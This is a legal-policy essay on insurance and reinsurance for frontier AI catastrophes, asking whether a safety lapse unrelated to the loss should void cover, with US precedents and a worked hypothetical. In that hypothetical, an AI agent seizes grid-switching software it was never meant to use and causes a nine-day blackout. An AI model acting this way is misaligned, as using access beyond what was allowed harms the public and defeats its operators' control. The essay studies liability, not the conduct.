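Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, thought it absurd to suppose that farmers read the Federal Register. He wrote that a farmer who studied it for every rule that might affect him "would never get time to plant any crops." Jackson would have held the government to the standards of fair dealing that the more progressive states imposed on private insurers. His complaint is weaker for a frontier developer, which can afford lawyers to read regulations, but stronger for the victims of a catastrophe, who have no contract to read.

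*Merrill* does not establish that an irrelevant breach defeats a claim on the government. The farmers had not broken a promise, because reseeded wheat was never covered, and nobody asked whether reseeding had made the wheat more vulnerable to drought, which it may have done. Frankfurter's reasoning is still a problem for a developer, because once a regulation makes payment depend on meeting a safety condition, a court has little room to excuse a harmless breach. If an official at a federal safety agency told a developer that a late test did not matter, the developer could rely on that only if the official had authority to waive the test.

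### Flood claims and strict compliance

Courts have taken this reasoning far in federal flood insurance cases. Private companies sell and administer many of the policies, but federal regulations set the wording and the government ultimately pays the claims. The policy requires a homeowner to submit a sworn statement of the loss within 60 days of the flood. In *Gowland v. Aetna* (1998), a federal appeals court refused a couple's claim because they had not submitted the statement, and rejected their argument that the company had waived the requirement by its conduct. Another appeals court relied on *Merrill* to enforce the same requirement strictly in *Flick v. Liberty Mutual* (2000).

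These decisions are hard on homeowners, but they concern paperwork after a loss. Section 11 would not excuse a missing proof of loss either, because that requirement has nothing to do with preventing floods. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a court would do about a lapsed fire certificate. But the courts' reasoning would apply equally to a safety condition, because they treat the policy's conditions as limits on what Congress has authorised the government to spend.

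In *Howard v. Federal Crop Insurance Corp.* (1976), by contrast, an appeals court held that tobacco farmers in North Carolina did not automatically forfeit their claim by breaking a term of their policy. After claiming for a damaged crop, they had ploughed under the stalks before the corporation inspected them, which the policy forbade. The court held that this clause was a promise and not a condition precedent. It noted that another clause in the same policy expressly used the words "condition precedent", which suggested that the corporation knew how to create one.

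*Howard* qualifies *Merrill*. A court must enforce the conditions for public payment, but it first has to decide whether a requirement is such a condition. If a federal scheme merely ordered developers to run safety tests and fined those that did not, a court would have no good reason to treat a breach as forfeiting payment. The danger arises when the scheme makes compliance a condition of payment without addressing causation.

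### Whether state statutes would fill the gap

A developer or insurer denied cover under such a condition might invoke an anti-technicality statute, as the houseboat owner did in *Wilburn Boat*. But many of these statutes are as narrow as the Texas one, and even a broad one like Nebraska's would have to apply to reinsurance, which states often regulate separately from insurance sold to the public.

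Federal law might displace the statute anyway. Under the standard flood policy, federal law alone governs disputes over claims handling, and the crop insurance statute overrides inconsistent state laws. Congress would probably include a similar provision in an AI scheme. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally keeps federal statutes from overriding state insurance laws by accident, but it exempts statutes that specifically concern insurance, as an AI reinsurance act would.

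If Congress did not address the point, federal courts would usually apply federal law to the government's own contracts. They sometimes borrow state law when there is no need for a uniform national rule. *Wilburn Boat* took roughly that approach, but the insurer there was private. If a court borrowed state law for public reinsurance, the same lapse could void one developer's cover but not another's, depending on where each had bought its policy. That would give the court a strong reason to prefer a single rule.

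If Congress displaced state law for the federal reinsurance but not for private policies, a statute like Nebraska's could require an insurer to pay a developer despite a breach that did not contribute to the loss, while the same breach defeated the insurer's own claim on the reinsurance. The insurer would be in Vesta's position, but it could not count on an American court to align the two contracts as the House of Lords did. The Lords' reasoning depends on what two commercial parties intended, whereas under *Merrill* courts must look to the rules set by Congress or the agency.

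### Writing the rule into the scheme

To be reliable, a causal-link rule would therefore have to appear in the scheme's own law, either in the statute or in agency regulations. In *Merrill*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress had to leave many details of crop insurance to the agency, whose regulations were as binding as an act. An agency could adopt a causal-link rule for AI in the same way, although a later administration could then repeal it without Congress. Strict compliance would also help the developer here, because a court would have to enforce a rule that excused irrelevant breaches.

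The rule would have to govern both the developer's insurance policy and the insurer's reinsurance contract. A federal regulation that covered only the reinsurance would still let the insurer refuse claims for breaches that did not cause the loss. The government could avoid this by reinsuring only policies that contain the same rule and test of causation. It would also have to specify what happens when the insurer breaks one of its own promises, such as the annual audit, since the developer and the victims have even less control over the insurer's conduct than over each other's.

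A simpler design would have the state reimburse its share of whatever a court orders the insurer to pay. In the pollution case, Lord Phillips pointed out that the reinsurance market was free to write such contracts. The insurer would then have to dispute causation only once. But the state's liability would depend on the law governing each private policy, and an insurer that bore only the first $500 million of a $15 billion claim would have limited reason to contest the rest.

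## How existing public schemes treat breaches of safety rules

Congress has already backed several dangerous or hard-to-insure activities with public money, and each time it has had to decide what consequences a breach of the rules should have. Stetler cites nuclear power, crop insurance and terrorism insurance as precedents for reinsuring AI, and commercial space launch is another. These schemes mostly still pay after an ordinary breach of a safety rule and punish the breach in other ways, such as with a fine or a higher premium. When they do withhold public money because of unsafe conduct, they usually require that the conduct caused the loss.

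### Nuclear power companies

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full liability for a reactor accident. The act's main provision, *Indemnification and limitation of liability* in the U.S. Code, requires the owner of a large reactor to buy as much private liability insurance as it can get on reasonable terms and to join an industry pool. If an accident exhausts the insurance, the pool's members pay up to $95.8 million per reactor, before adjustment for inflation. The act limits total liability to roughly the sum of the insurance and the pool. If the damage is greater, Congress has committed to considering further compensation.

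The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, indemnifies only companies that it requires to carry less than $560 million of their own protection. A small reactor with $200 million of protection would get up to $360 million of federal cover. Large reactors have far more than $560 million through the pool, so they no longer get this indemnity.

A licensee's safety duties come from its licence and NRC regulations, and the act does not make the indemnity depend on meeting them. The act lets the NRC add its own terms, but the NRC's standard contract, eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, keeps the indemnity in force even if the licensee fails to meet its obligations under the agreement. A missed inspection therefore doesn't void the indemnity, even if it caused the accident. The NRC can instead fine the licensee, or suspend or revoke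 its licence.

The act also makes it easier for victims to win claims. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a serious release of radiation that meets set criteria, the NRC can hold licensees and their insurers to a waiver of any defence based on fault. Victims then don't have to prove that anybody broke a safety rule. The waiver does not create cover that the insurance policy or indemnity lacks, so a strict safety warranty in a private policy could in principle still leave victims unpaid. But the NRC can prescribe the terms of the private insurance it requires, so it can keep such warranties out.

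If a reactor owner cannot pay its share into the pool, the NRC may pay it and recover the money later. The NRC can secure the debt with a claim on the reactor and its revenue, and can make the owner agree in advance to lose its licence automatically. Columbia Casualty also funded the Cottage Health settlement first and tried to recover the money afterwards, but the NRC has much better security. A surviving reactor can earn money for decades, whereas a bankrupt AI developer's most valuable assets might be its staff, who can leave, and a model that nobody wants to run after a catastrophe.

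Reactor owners face pressure from their own industry as well as from fines and licensing. Trout (2024), who wants AI liability modelled on the nuclear scheme, describes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* how the industry's inspection body got a utility's chief executive fired. He had not heeded warnings, and the body shared them with the company's board and the NRC.

### The Energy Department's contractors

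Companies and universities run the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and weapons plants under contract. The Department must indemnify them for accidents until the end of 2065, up to $10 billion per accident before adjustment for inflation. The indemnity has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

By the 1980s this was hard to defend, because the public had learned of contamination around weapons plants such as Fernald in Ohio. The Department's authority to sign new indemnities also expired in August 1987. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for a group of contractors, dates the lapse to 1987 and 1988.

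Congress restored the authority in August 1988 through the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*. Some legislators had wanted contractors to repay the government after accidents caused by their gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress instead kept the full indemnity and let the Department fine indemnified contractors up to $100,000 per violation per day for breaking its nuclear safety rules. Congress also made it a crime for a contractor's managers or employees to break those rules knowingly and wilfully, if the violation caused a nuclear accident or would have caused one if undetected.

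Two good arguments supported this compromise. The indemnity would fund the public's compensation, so cancelling it would have punished the people who lived near the plant. The Department also needed companies to run its plants for a fairly modest fee, and few would have risked all their assets on whether a court found gross negligence. A fine avoids both problems, and the Department can impose it before anyone gets hurt.

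Congress tied the fine to the indemnity by letting the Department fine only contractors that have an indemnity agreement, and their subcontractors and suppliers. A contractor keeps its indemnity even if its breach caused an accident, and in return it accepts fines even for breaches that do no damage.

The weakness of this approach is that the fines are too small. In the earlier example of an insured AI developer, a breach added $200 million a year in expected harm. At $100,000 a day, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $36.5 million, less than a fifth of that. Adjustments for inflation have since raised the daily limit, but not enough to close the gap. Congress also exempted several non-profit operators from the fines, including the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos. It ended the exemption in 2005, but limited a non-profit's penalties in any year to the fee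 it earns from the contract.

### Rocket launches

A company that launches rockets from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must insure itself against claims by the public, up to an amount that the FAA sets for each licence. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the FAA bases that amount on the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, but cannot require more than $500 million of cover. The federal government then pays successful claims above the required insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress provides the money. SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill, which became law in December 2024, extended this promise from September 2025 to September 2028.

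The U.S. government still pays launch claims that exceed the licensee's insurance after most safety breaches. Section 50915 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, bars payment only for the part of a claim in which the harm "results from willful misconduct by the licensee". This is a contribution test that applies only to willful misconduct. If an engineer forgets a required inspection and the rocket explodes as a result, the government still pays. If managers launch a rocket knowing that its self-destruct system is broken, and the rocket hits a town that a working system would have saved, the government cannot pay. But if that rocket explodes on the launch pad because of a cracked fuel tank, the government still pays, because the broken system did not contribute to the harm.

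The FAA's regulation words the exception differently from the statute. Under eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government does not pay for harm that results from wilful misconduct "by the party seeking payment". The difference matters when victims sue several companies. Suppose the launch company's managers ignored a known defect, and the victims also win a judgment against an engine supplier that knew nothing about it. The government could pay the supplier's share under the regulation, but the statute, read literally, would forbid this because the launch company's misconduct caused the harm. The FAA's version is fairer to the supplier, but a regulation cannot authorise a payment that the statute bars.

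Section 50915 is better read as leaving the federal cover in place after a careless breach during a licensed launch. The government might also argue that it owes nothing after a serious licence violation, because the section covers only activity "carried out under the license". A launch with no licence clearly falls outside those words. But if every violation took a launch outside them, Congress would hardly have needed a separate exception for wilful misconduct.

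The private insurance underneath is less secure. A policy normally covers the launch company, its customers, their contractors and the government. The FAA's rules don't allow one party's conduct to invalidate the policy for the others, even if the launch company never pays the premium. But the insurer may hold a breach of a warranty or condition against the party that committed it. The rules don't require the breach to have contributed to the loss, so its effect depends on the policy and the state law that governs it.

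This can leave the first layer of damage uncovered. Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance, and falling debris causes $600 million of damage for which only the launch company is liable. The company has broken a warranty unrelated to the damage, and the law governing its policy allows strict forfeiture, so the insurer could refuse to pay the first $200 million. The government would still pay the other $400 million, because its share starts above the amount of insurance the FAA required, whether or not the insurer pays. The government can also fill gaps left by policy exclusions that are usual in the market, but a forfeited claim is not such an exclusion. Victims would have to collect the $200 million from the company itself.

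The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that breaks the insurance rules. Violating the launch statute, its regulations or the licence can also bring a civil penalty, which the statute sets at up to $100,000 a day. These penalties do not require an accident or a causal link between the violation and a loss.

### Two rules for farmers

Federal crop insurance, which did not cover the Merrills' reseeded wheat, now has one rule for poor farming and another for environmental damage. Private companies sell the policies, and the government subsidises the premiums and reinsures the companies.

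Section 1508 of Title 7 of the U.S. Code excludes from federal crop insurance any losses "due to" a farmer's neglect or malfeasance, failure to reseed where that is customary, or failure to follow good farming practices. The words "due to" require a causal link, and the policies deny cover only for the part of the loss that the breach caused. Suppose a farmer's policy guarantees 100 bushels an acre, and she harvests 40. Drought destroyed 45 of the missing bushels, and weeds that she failed to control destroyed the other 15. The insurer counts those 15 bushels as harvested and pays for the 45. If hail had destroyed the whole crop before the weeds could do any harm, she would recover in full.

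The crop insurance policy defines "good farming practices" by what agricultural experts in the area generally recognise, and those experts have seen many seasons of the same crops. An AI insurer might impose a "best practice" condition that sounds just as vague, but frontier AI has no comparable body of settled opinion yet. A farmer who disagrees with the insurer's judgement can ask the Agriculture Department to review it and can then go to court, though a judge may overturn the Department's decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious.

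The second rule covers soil and wetlands. Under sections 3811 and 3821 of Title 16, a farmer must not grow crops on highly erodible land without an approved conservation plan, or drain a wetland to farm it. In 1985, Congress barred farmers who did either from getting crop insurance. It dropped that link in 1996 and restored it in a different form in 2014. A farmer who breaks this rule now loses the federal subsidy on crop insurance premiums but can still buy the insurance at full price.

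The farmer loses the subsidy only for insurance years that begin after the government has made a final decision that he broke the rules, including any appeals. He keeps it for the current year and all earlier ones, and the violation does not reduce his claim payments for those years. If he drains a wetland in spring and hail destroys his maize in July, the insurer still owes him for the hail.

Losing the subsidy can still be expensive. The government pays about 60% of the average premium, so a farmer whose insurance costs $10,000 would pay all of it instead of about $4,000. He may also lose farm loans and other federal payments. These penalties apply whether or not the violation caused a crop loss, and it rarely will, because draining a wetland often makes the land more productive. Congress was using the subsidy to protect the environment, not to reduce the risk to insured crops.

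Of these rules, this one is closest to a penalty for breaching an unrelated condition. To make farmers take the condition seriously, Congress raised the price of future cover for those who breach it, but left their claims alone. Farmers also get notice, because the government has to establish the violation first and they can appeal, whereas Great Lakes relied on the yacht's expired tags only after the grounding.

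### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to sharing their losses. An insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million that year. In December 2019, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2027, and no later extension appears to have become law.

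The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) imposes no safety duty on the policyholder, such as a requirement that an office tower have barriers or guards. An insurer can require them in its own policy, and state law determines what happens if the owner breaches that term. The government shares the cost if state law makes the insurer pay despite a breach that didn't contribute to the loss, but pays nothing if the insurer lawfully refuses the claim.

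TRIA resembles the simple design in which the state reimburses part of whatever the private insurer owes. But under TRIA the insurer bears 20% of every dollar of loss above its deductible, which gives it more reason to contest a doubtful claim.

The act's own conditions bind the insurer. Under section 103(b), the Treasury may not pay its share of a loss unless the insurer clearly told the policyholder the price of terrorism cover and the share of losses the government would pay. The insurer must also process the claim properly and certify that it has followed the rules. The disclosure condition has no causal-link rule, so a missing price notice can prevent the Treasury from paying even though it is very unlikely to have contributed to an attack.

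Suppose an insurer with a $200 million deductible suffers $700 million of losses in an attack. The government would pay 80% of the $500 million above the deductible, or $400 million. If the insurer had failed to send the notice for policies that account for $100 million of the losses, it would forfeit about $80 million of the government's payment but still owe its customers the full $700 million.

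This is close to strict forfeiture, but the loss falls on the insurer that made the mistake, and policyholders are still paid as long as that insurer is able to pay. The Treasury can also fine an insurer that breaks the rules, in most cases up to $1 million before adjustment for inflation. A harsher condition could be dangerous even here, because an insurer that forfeited its reinsurance for an entire catastrophe might fail and leave its policyholders unpaid.

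### Conditional protection from lawsuits

A government can stop people from bringing claims against a developer, instead of helping the developer pay them. This protection is called a *liability shield*, and legislators often attach conditions to it, as insurers do with cover.

U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

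The bill contains both a strict rule and a causal-link rule. To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures. If the developer never publishes the model card, it has no immunity for any error, including one the card would not have mentioned. The same seems true if it blacks out a line of the specification without giving a written reason, since giving that reason is also a condition of immunity.

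The rule for late updates is different. The developer has 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update "proximately causes", meaning that the connection is close enough for the law to recognise. For example, a developer might learn on May 1 that its medical assistant sometimes misreads decimal points, and publish nothing. If a doctor relies on a misread dose in June and harms a patient, the patient can sue if a warning would have prevented the mistake. The missed deadline does not allow a patient harmed by an unrelated translation error to sue.

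The bill could be read more strictly, because it also requires the developer to "continuously" maintain the documents to qualify for immunity at all. A lawyer for the second patient could argue that a developer with an outdated model card has failed to maintain it, and so has no immunity for any error. That reading would make the separate rule on late updates pointless, and courts usually avoid such readings. The bill also withholds immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct, whatever the developer has published.

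California considered a shield of its own in an earlier version of Senate Bill 813, then dropped it. Pillsbury, a law firm, described it as a "certification shield", under which private organisations approved by the state would certify AI products. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if the model held a certificate from one of these organisations at the time of the injury, though the injured person could have rebutted the presumption with evidence. On that summary, a developer that lost its certificate over a biological safety test would apparently have lost the presumption even in a case about a cyberattack. Losing it would have meant only that the court did not start by assuming that the developer had been careful.

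Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reports that he also signed a companion bill to create a register of AI auditors. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set up a process by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make the developer liable.

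The signed law therefore contains no protection from liability that a breach could remove. A court can decide how much weight an audit deserves on the facts of each case. For example, it could treat an audit of a developer's network security as useful evidence in a case about stolen data, but largely ignore it in a case about dangerous medical advice.

### The schemes compared

The table shows what each scheme withholds after a breach. The two parts of the launch scheme, the crop scheme and the RISE Act have separate rows because their rules differ.

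| Scheme | Duty | What happens to the protection after a breach | Causal link needed to remove it | Other penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC indemnity for small reactors | Licence terms and NRC safety rules | It continues | Not applicable | Fines, loss of licence |
| Energy Department indemnity | Nuclear safety rules | It continues | Not applicable | Daily fines, prosecution of individuals |
| Space launch, federal payment | Licence terms and FAA rules | It continues unless wilful misconduct caused the harm | Yes | Fines, loss of licence |
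| Space launch, private insurance | Terms of the policy | The party in breach may lose its cover, but the others keep theirs | Depends on the policy and state law | Fines or loss of licence if FAA rules were broken |
| Crop insurance, farming practice | Good farming practices | The insurer deducts losses due to poor practice | Yes | Fines and exclusion for fraud |
| Crop insurance, soil and wetlands | Conservation rules | Claims continue, but the farmer loses future premium subsidy | No | Loss of farm loans and other payments |
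| TRIA | Insurer's disclosure and claims handling | The insurer can lose the federal share on the affected policy | No | Fines on the insurer |
| RISE Act bill, first publication | Model card, specification and documentation | The developer has no immunity | No | None in the bill |
| RISE Act bill, late update | Revision within 30 days | The developer loses immunity for harm that the delay caused | Yes | None in the bill |
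| SB 813 as signed | None, since audits are voluntary | There is no shield to lose | Not applicable | None for developers |

The nuclear schemes can keep the indemnity in place after a safety breach because the government has other ways to enforce safety. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at power reactors, so it can find and punish a lapse long before an accident. The Energy Department owns the sites where its contractors work, and can cut a contractor's fees or hire a replacement. No federal agency has comparable control over frontier AI developers. The Energy Department's contractors also take on nuclear risks to do the government's work, which gives them a better claim to unconditional protection than a company that builds AI models for its own profit.

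A rocket launch is a much smaller and more predictable danger than an AI model. The $1.5 billion limit is worth roughly $4 billion today, and the FAA can model where debris would fall before it approves a flight, whereas nobody can calculate the one-in-ten-million loss from an AI model with similar confidence. The government appears never to have paid a claim from the public under the launch scheme, so no court has had to decide how close the link between wilful misconduct and harm must be.

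A farmer who neglects a field bears the cost when a crop insurer deducts the bushels lost to weeds, but much of the cost of refusing an AI developer's liability claim falls on strangers. The subsidy penalty doesn't have that problem, but it works only on somebody who expects to buy insurance again. A farmer usually plants another crop the next year, whereas a developer that has caused a catastrophe may have no future premiums for the government to raise. The penalty would therefore have to apply when an inspector found the breach, before any catastrophe.

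Policyholders under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) are victims of a deliberate attack, so Congress had little reason to punish their carelessness. But an AI developer may have created the danger. TRIA is therefore a better guide to how a state should treat the private insurers it backs than to how it should treat a developer's safety breaches.

Liability shields are the weakest comparison, because a strict condition on a shield has nearly the opposite effect on victims from a strict condition on insurance. If a developer loses its immunity over a missing model card, the people it has harmed can sue it more easily. Losing its insurance over the same lapse would leave it owing them just as much, with less money to pay them.

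## Should an unrelated lapse void a frontier developer's public reinsurance?

Public reinsurance for AI catastrophes is only a proposal, so no court has had to decide whether a lapse unrelated to the loss should void it. A hypothetical case can show how each existing insurance rule would apply.

In March 2029, an AI agent that a utility uses to schedule repairs takes control of switching software it was never meant to use. It damages dozens of transformers and shuts down a regional power grid for nine days. Hospitals, factories and households win $20 billion in damages from the agent's developer, which has only $5 billion of its own. As in the earlier example of the lapsed fire certificate, the developer has a $15 billion liability policy, and the state reimburses the insurer for anything it pays above $500 million.

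The policy and the reinsurance contain the same three conditions. The developer must test every six months whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, give the insurer an independent audit of its safety practices by January 31 each year, and monitor its agents to a stated standard. When the grid fails on March 14, the biological weapons test is two months overdue and the audit is six weeks late, but the monitoring has met the standard. The auditor finishes in April and finds no fault with the way the developer controlled its agents.

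### Real duties behind the conditions

These conditions resemble duties that developers already have or will soon have. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), large frontier developers must publish, implement and annually update a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's own use of its models.

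Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. So no developer owes an audit yet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

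Congress may extend the idea through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026. Weil (2026) reports in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. He objects that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Banning payment that depends on the audit's result does not fully solve this, because a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract.

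The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers dangers including biological misuse, loss of control over models and cyberattacks. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code.

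Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and each framework includes tests for biological misuse. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them, so an insurance contract that requires a developer to follow its framework should refer to a dated version. Otherwise, the developer could relax the condition halfway through the policy.

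Some private insurance already depends on conditions like these. CSIS reports that AIUC, the firm Trout works for, insures only companies certified under its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter.

Copying a legal duty into an insurance contract can make breaking it much more expensive. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act and that private parties have no right to sue under it. A late audit might bring a civil penalty under the act, but if the insurance contract made timely audits a strict condition, the developer could lose $15 billion of cover.

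### The blackout under four rules

Under strict forfeiture, either lapse alone defeats the claim, even though the developer met the monitoring condition, which was the one most relevant to the blackout. The insurer pays nothing, so the state has nothing to reimburse, and victims go without $15 billion.

Section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015* could help the developer if the late audit were the only lapse. When a policyholder misses a deadline in a warranty, the Act treats the breach as remedied once the risk is essentially what the parties originally had in mind. If the auditor had reported on March 1 and found nothing wrong, cover would have resumed two weeks before the blackout. But if the agent had taken over the switching software in February and waited, the developer would still have had no cover, because the loss would be attributable to something that happened during the breach.

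Section 11 treats the two lapses differently. The biological test reduces the risk of a particular kind of loss, and the developer can easily show that the delay could not have made a blackout more likely. Showing this would be harder if the policy had banned the release of any model that had not passed the test, because the insurer could argue that the agent should not have been working for the utility at all. The New Zealand court that rejected a similar argument about the hired-out tractor would probably reject this one too, because the missing biological test did not make the agent dangerous to a power grid.

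The late audit is a bigger problem. The developer has to prove that the delay could not have increased the risk, but an audit of all its safety practices might reveal a weakness in how it controls agents. The clean report in April helps, but the Law Commissions did not want courts to consider how well a missing precaution would have worked. An English court might therefore disregard the report and let the insurer refuse the claim, even though the developer would have kept its cover if the audit had been on time.

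Under a contribution test like Nebraska's, the insurer must prove that one of the lapses helped cause the blackout. It has no evidence that the biological test mattered, and April's report suggests that the late audit didn't either. So the insurer pays $15 billion, the state reimburses $14.5 billion, and victims receive all they are owed.

Proportionate reduction avoids an all-or-nothing result. The UK Act uses it when a business carelessly or innocently misinforms an insurer before buying a policy, and the insurer would have charged more if it had known the truth. The insurer pays a percentage of the claim:

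percentage paid = (premium actually charged ÷ premium it would have charged) × 100

The Act does not apply this formula to safety conditions, but an AI scheme could. If the developer paid a premium of $190 million and the insurer would have charged $200 million had it expected the lapses, the insurer would pay 95% of the claim, or $14.25 billion.

Victims would then be $750 million short because of lapses that probably did them no harm. If the state also cut its own payment by the same 5%, it would reimburse only about $13.06 billion of the $13.75 billion above the threshold, and the insurer would bear $1.19 billion instead of $500 million. To prevent this, the scheme would have to apply the reduction only once.

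The following table assumes that both contracts use the same rule.

| Rule | Overdue biological test | Late audit | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict forfeiture | Defeats the claim | Defeats the claim | $15 billion |
| Section 11 | No effect | Probably defeats the claim | Probably $15 billion |
| Contribution test, with the burden on the insurer | No effect | No effect | Nothing |
| Proportionate reduction | Reduces the payment slightly | Reduces the payment slightly | $750 million |

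### One promise to follow the framework

If the audit had been on time, the overdue biological test would be the only lapse. Section 11 would protect the developer if the policy set out three separate conditions. But the insurer could replace them with a single promise by the developer to follow its published safety framework, and the same lapse could then defeat the claim.

This is because the High Court in *MOK*, the case about the uncertified pipelines, considered the effect of complying with the whole term. Complying with the whole framework, including its rules on agents, could clearly reduce the risk of a blackout. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the developer broke a rule about biology.

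The developer could ask the court to reject that reading, since the remarks in *MOK* are not binding, or to treat each commitment in the framework as a separate term. But the insurer could reply that a promise about nearly every aspect of safety defines the risk as a whole, so section 11 does not apply.

A single promise to follow the whole framework would also discourage developers from writing detailed ones. A company that makes 200 specific commitments would have far more ways to lose its cover than one that makes 20 vague ones. The Illinois and California laws rely on developers to write down what they will do, so an insurance condition that punished them for being specific would undermine those laws.

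### One understaffed team

Suppose the three conditions are still separate and both lapses still occur, but one small team runs the biological tests, prepares the audit and reviews alerts about agents. The team can do 100 days' work a month. Reviewing the alerts properly takes 110 days, the biological test 20 and the audit 10. The team postpones the test and the audit to concentrate on alerts, but still has to rush. It looks at every alert within a day, as the monitoring standard requires, but dismisses the one that would have revealed what the agent was doing to the grid.

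The lapses and the blackout now have a common cause, but the overdue biological test still did not contribute to the blackout. If the team had done the test on time, it would have had only 80 days for the alerts and rushed them even more. The condition required a test, not a larger team, so it would not help the insurer to reply that a company that took the test seriously would have hired more people, who could also have reviewed alerts. Song's reading of section 11 leads to the same answer, because skipping biological tests is not the sort of breach that causes blackouts, even though companies that skip them may well have more blackouts.

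The audit is different, because an auditor who examines internal controls should notice that a team has 100 days to do 140 days' work. The developer would almost certainly lose under section 11. But a contribution test would require the insurer to prove that an audit delivered on January 31 would have led the developer to hire and train more reviewers by March 14, and it probably couldn't.

If an insurer is worried about understaffing, it should write a condition about staffing. Trout and colleagues recommend that investigators examine the organisational decisions behind an AI incident as well as the technical failure, including whether human oversight worked. Such an investigation would probably uncover the understaffing here, but the understaffing would be a breach only if the policy had a condition against it, such as one requiring a certain number of trained reviewers for every thousand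 agents. That breach would be directly linked to the dismissed alert, and the insurer would not need to use the biological test as a proxy.

### Voiding the cover to protect taxpayers

No writer on AI insurance seems to have argued explicitly that an unrelated breach should void public cover, though some come close. Trout and colleagues write that falling out of compliance with a safety standard can serve as a "contractual hook for claims refusal", without saying that the lapse must have caused the loss. But they are discussing private insurance for AI agents. Trout also lists refusing claims among insurers' tools, but his example of a broken policy term is gross negligence, not a harmless lapse. The rest of the case has to come from arguments for strict forfeiture in ordinary insurance.

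The best argument for strict forfeiture is that a causal-link rule may give a developer little financial reason to test for a danger that is very unlikely but would be terrible. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a biological catastrophe and a 0.9% chance of causing some other catastrophe, and its policy would cover either in full. If it skips the biological test, a causal-link rule could deny it cover only for a biological catastrophe, at an average cost to the developer of no more than $5 million a year. Strict forfeiture would deny it cover for any catastrophe, at an average cost of $50 million a year.

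Another argument for voiding the cover is fairness to taxpayers. The state agreed to bear most of the loss in return for safety measures. A developer that did not carry them out has broken that agreement, whether or not the lapse caused the loss.

However, strict forfeiture threatens the same $50 million for an audit that is one day late. A government would also be unlikely to carry out the threat, since, as Trout points out, it could hardly refuse relief after a major disaster. If the government voided the reinsurance and then spent $10 billion on relief for the blackout, taxpayers would save $4.5 billion and victims would still be $5 billion short. The insurer would save $500 million, even though it had collected the premium.

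A defender of forfeiture could reply that only the developer needs to believe the threat, because the state could compensate victims and still let the company go bankrupt. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that victims should be paid despite the breach.

### Denying cover only for connected breaches

The case for a causal-link rule also comes mainly from insurance law, especially the Law Commissions' burglar-alarm example. CSIS makes the nearest argument about AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS calls this excessive because a lawyer could deprive the defendant of cover by mentioning AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. CSIS is criticising an exclusion, not a penalty for a breach, but its reasoning would also apply to a developer denied cover for a blackout because it ran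 a biological test late.

A causal-link rule also makes it safer for developers to admit mistakes. Under strict forfeiture, a developer that discovers it missed a test stands to lose $15 billion of cover if its insurer finds out. Under a causal-link rule, it can report the lapse without risking its cover for blackouts, and the insurer can press it to do the test. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of liability already leads companies to hide what they learn from incidents. Strict forfeiture would give them another reason to do so.

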